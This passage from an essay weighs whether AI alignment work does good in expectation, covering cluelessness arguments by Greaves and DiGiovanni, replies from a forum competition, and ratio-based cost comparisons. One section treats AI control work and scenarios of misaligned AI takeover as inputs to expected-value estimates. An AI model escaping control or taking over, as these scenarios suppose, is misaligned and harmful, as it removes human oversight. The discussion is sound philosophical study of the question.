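The case for alignment work depends less on this dispute than the case for Wilkinson's research project does, because a government deciding whether to fund the field faces probabilities of a few percent or more. The dispute matters more for individuals, and for anyone whose case rests on the future being astronomically large. If a career has a 1 in 130,000 chance of preventing a takeover, and there is a 3% chance that later risk falls low enough for a very long future, the chance of both is about 1 in 4 million.

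### Not knowing the sign

All these positions assume that people can at least tell whether alignment work helps. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves asks when such a judgement is justified. Even helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, changing which children they conceive and everything those children later do. These effects don't actually cancel out, just as a walker who takes 10,000 equal steps, each randomly forward or backward, ends up on average about 80 steps from the start. But before the act, every story in which helping leads to disaster has an equally plausible counterpart in which not helping does, so the unforeseeable effects don't change the expected value.

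Greaves thinks other cases are harder. Malaria nets save children's lives, which affects the size of future populations, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so nothing justifies treating them as equally strong. She suggests representing such uncertainty with a set of probability functions instead of one. If the nets raise expected value under some of these functions and lower it under others, we may be unable to say whether distributing them is better in expectation.

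According to the philosopher Simon Friederich, she responds by favouring work that aims at the long term from the start. Alignment seems to be work of this kind, but DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that it doesn't escape the problem, because we are unaware of many possible futures and have only a rough understanding of those we can name. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers both a universe of paperclips and one where people keep 1% of everything.

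DiGiovanni illustrates this with AI control, which tries to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. In one of his cases, control work lowers the chance of a future run by rogue AI by 2 percentage points. Of those 2 points, 1 goes to rule by benevolent humans, 0.1 to rule by malevolent humans and 0.9 to other outcomes. On his scale, rogue AI is worth 0.7, malevolent rule −0.2 and the other outcomes 0. The work raises the expected value of the future by 0.0058 if benevolent rule is worth 2, but lowers it by 0.0122 if benevolent rule is worth 0.2.

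For the work to break even, benevolent rule would have to be worth about 1.4, twice as much as rogue AI, because nearly half of the rogue futures that the work prevents become worthless instead. In another of his cases, the sign changes because control work makes companies complacent, which makes a rogue future more likely.

DiGiovanni says he pulled the numbers "out of thin air" to illustrate that nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. He would call one action better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every reasonable probability function. Control work doesn't meet this standard, so he concludes that people concerned only with the overall good should suspend judgement about it. His example shows that wide ranges can leave it unclear whether the expected value is positive or negative, but not that the evidence leaves the ranges this wide. Greaves and MacAskill think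 it doesn't. In their view, no reasonable set of probability functions includes one on which work to reduce AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100.

MacAskill and Soares have suggested that we should treat unknown effects as cancelling out if we don't know which way they point. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) replies that each new consideration we discover should change what we expect of those still undiscovered, so exact cancellation is implausible. Richard Ngo has argued that everyday decisions also involve vague models and unforeseen possibilities, yet we aren't clueless about them. DiGiovanni accepts that the difference is one of degree, but thinks it is large enough to matter, because in everyday life we understand the mechanisms better and considerations reverse our conclusions less often.

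The EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) published further replies, chosen from 76 competition entries. Thornley's entry argued that even DiGiovanni's kind of uncertainty rules some actions out. Suppose two probability functions are both reasonable. Funding alignment is worth 10 on one and −10 on the other, opposing it is worth −10 and 10, and a third option is worth −1 on both. Neither funding nor opposing alignment beats the third option on both functions, but tossing a coin to choose between them is worth 0 on each, which rules out the third option.

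Magnus Vinding proposed preferences that come in degrees, so that a small overlap between two options' ranges of value no longer removes all guidance. One of his measures divides the difference between the ranges' midpoints by the sum of their half-widths. If alignment work is worth between −2 and 10 and the alternative between −3 and 3, the preference for alignment work has degree 4/9.

A third approach, called bracketing, is to set aside the effects we are clueless about and act on the rest. This may favour work whose benefits come soon. Alignment could still be such work, because it could save the lives of people alive today.

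According to *Results*, Will Aldred's account of the competition, the judges saw promise in these ideas but didn't significantly change their minds. They objected, for instance, that an action can be best under one probability function and terrible under another, and that nobody knows exactly where the ranges end. Their verdict is weak evidence that the replies fail, because DiGiovanni was one of the three judges and credits another, Jesse Clifton, with key points in his own argument.

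*A case for ignoring unawareness* replies that if DiGiovanni's argument leaves us with no reason to choose anything, we lose nothing by assuming it is wrong. DiGiovanni points out that we would still have other reasons, such as honesty and compassion, and these might favour different actions. His argument also gives no long-run reason to prefer another cause to alignment, since it applies to every cause equally.

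### What rough estimates are good for

An inaccurate estimate can still help people choose. Greaves notes that someone can judge which of two acts has the higher expected value, and by how much, without knowing the expected value of either. Anything the two acts have in common cancels out when they are compared.

Suppose one alignment project lowers the chance of takeover by Δ₁ and another by Δ₂. If N is the number of lives in the best feasible future, the projects are worth Δ₁(A − U)N and Δ₂(A − U)N, and the ratio between them is Δ₁/Δ₂. The disagreements about A and U make no difference, and neither does the gap between Newberry's smallest and largest futures, which is a factor of 10⁴⁰. Compared with a project that lowers the chance of extinction by Δ₃, the first project is worth about

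(Δ₁/Δ₃) × (1 − U/A)

times as much, if nobody else would use the galaxies that people left empty. N cancels again, and only the ratio of U to A remains. The last factor is 5/6 on Greenblatt's figures, 1 on Soares's view and 0 on Barnett's.

The cancellation works only if both projects help in the same kinds of worlds. If one project succeeds only when alignment is easy and the other only when it is hard, the futures they protect may differ in value.

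Writing the inputs down also shows people what they disagree about. Greenblatt's and Barnett's figures show that their dispute about whether alignment matters is over U, so better forecasts of takeover wouldn't settle it. Such forecasts might settle a dispute between a superforecaster and someone at MIRI.

We can also ask how wrong an input would have to be to change a decision. At $4,000 per life, $1 million spent on health programmes saves 250 lives. If the best feasible future holds 10¹⁴ lives and A − U is 0.5, spending the money on alignment does more good if it lowers the chance of takeover by more than 1 in 200 billion. Christiano's estimate with diminishing returns implies a reduction of about 1 in 240,000, which makes alignment about 800,000 times as good. Even the severe correction for the optimiser's curse, which turned 1,000 into 4, would leave it about 15 times as good. Mistakes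 of a few orders of magnitude therefore can't reverse this comparison, but getting the sign wrong would, and a good reason to disregard small probabilities or people in the far future might.
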